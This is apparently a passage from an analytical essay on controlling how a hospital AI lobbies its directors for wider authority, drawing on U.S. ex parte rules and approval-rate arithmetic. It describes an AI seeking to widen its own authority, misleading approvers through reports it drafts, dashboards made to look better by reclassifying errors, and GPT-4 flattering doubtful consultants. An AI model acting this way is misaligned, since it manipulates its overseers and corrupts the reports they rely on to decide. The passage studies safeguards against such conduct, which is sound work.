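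Timing raises a similar difficulty. The ban takes effect when the agency announces a hearing at the latest, or earlier for someone who knows the announcement is coming. An AI that decides when to file its own request always knows this in advance. A strict hospital would forbid the AI to raise the subject of its own authority except in the file, even when no request is pending.

The ban in section 557(d) also depends on where the speaker works, because it covers only people outside the agency. In a case recorded by the CFTC, the U.S. futures regulator, private parties complained about contacts between the agency's staff and the officials who would decide. Judge Painter held that the ban didn't apply because the division concerned was part of the agency. A different judge ordered the division to hand over its relevant written communications. A hospital's AI is likewise an insider, so a rule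 copied word for word from section 557(d) would leave it free to talk to anyone. The hospital's rule has to name the AI as a party to its own request.

### Staff, reports and dashboards

Even under a strict ban on contacting the directors, the AI could still influence them through the people and documents they rely on. The pharmacist's deputy may ask the AI to summarize the month's errors. The finance director's forecast may come from a spreadsheet that the AI updates, and a dashboard may show a falling error rate because the AI reclassified some of the errors. None of this mentions the request, so none of it would appear in the file the directors share.

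When approvers rely on the same source, one deception can mislead them all. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after several of its real signers approved a transfer that looked routine because they all relied on the same false display.

Leaks of this kind can undo the gain from wardens. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the AI has prepared a report that misleads all three directors and their wardens, and that otherwise the directors respond like the protected participants in the warden experiment. All three then consent to a bad request about

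$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.03 \approx 0.42$$

of the time, compared with 3 percent if the report is reliable. Better wardens wouldn't help much, because 40 of the 42 percentage points come from the report.

An independent source for one director helps far more, as in the earlier example of a shared record. If the pharmacist has such a source and still consents 30 percent of the time when the other two have been misled, the chance that all three consent falls to about 14 percent.

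Organizations could list the documents that the approvers used and mark those that the AI wrote, edited or selected. Where AI drafts most documents, nearly all of them may be marked, but the approvers would at least learn how little independent evidence they have. For the few requests that would widen the AI's authority, staff who brief an approver could prepare their notes from original records without using the AI. In a hospital, this might take a few days of a deputy's time, and a hospital that won't set that time aside probably shouldn't be making the decision.

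### What approvers lose by hearing less

Every limit on the AI also keeps true and useful information from the approvers. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended against a general ban on private contact in informal rulemaking, where agencies write general rules without a formal hearing (ACUS, 1977). It thought a ban would make the process complicated, slow and expensive and might keep relevant information from coming out. Instead, it asked agencies to put written comments on the merits in a public file.

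A federal appeals court had taken a stricter view in Home Box Office v. FCC. Nathanson (1977), in *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings*, summarizes the opinion as barring interested persons and officials from speaking privately with each other about the merits once the agency has given notice of a proposed rule.

It is hard to measure what approvers lose under these limits. Participants felt they had learned less from the capped AI, but false claims made people feel they had learned a lot as readily as true ones did, so that feeling is a poor guide. The warden experiment gives a more reliable measure, an 8.6-point loss in honest cases, and this loss grows when several people must agree. If each of three directors would accept a sound request 90 percent of the time without a warden and 81.4 percent with one, the chance that all three accept it falls from 73 to 54 percent.

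Whether independent wardens are worthwhile depends on how common bad requests are and how much harm they do. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests are bad. With independent wardens, the directors approve about 25 fewer bad requests and about 171 fewer sound ones, so the hospital loses nearly seven sound approvals for each bad one the wardens prevent. As with waiting periods, this is worthwhile only when a bad approval could do great harm, though the loss is smaller because the hospital can reconsider a refused request later.

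Limiting where the AI may speak sacrifices less than limiting how much it may say. The Administrative Procedure Act still entitles parties to submit proposed findings, objections and supporting reasons, and it requires the record to show a ruling on each.

A hospital could likewise have the AI file one written case. The directors would post their questions, and the AI would answer them, where all three directors could see. A director who asked about a particular ward would still get an answer, and the other two would see it. The hospital should also limit the length of the AI's replies, because GPT-4 responded to the consultants' doubts with more statistics and then with flattery.
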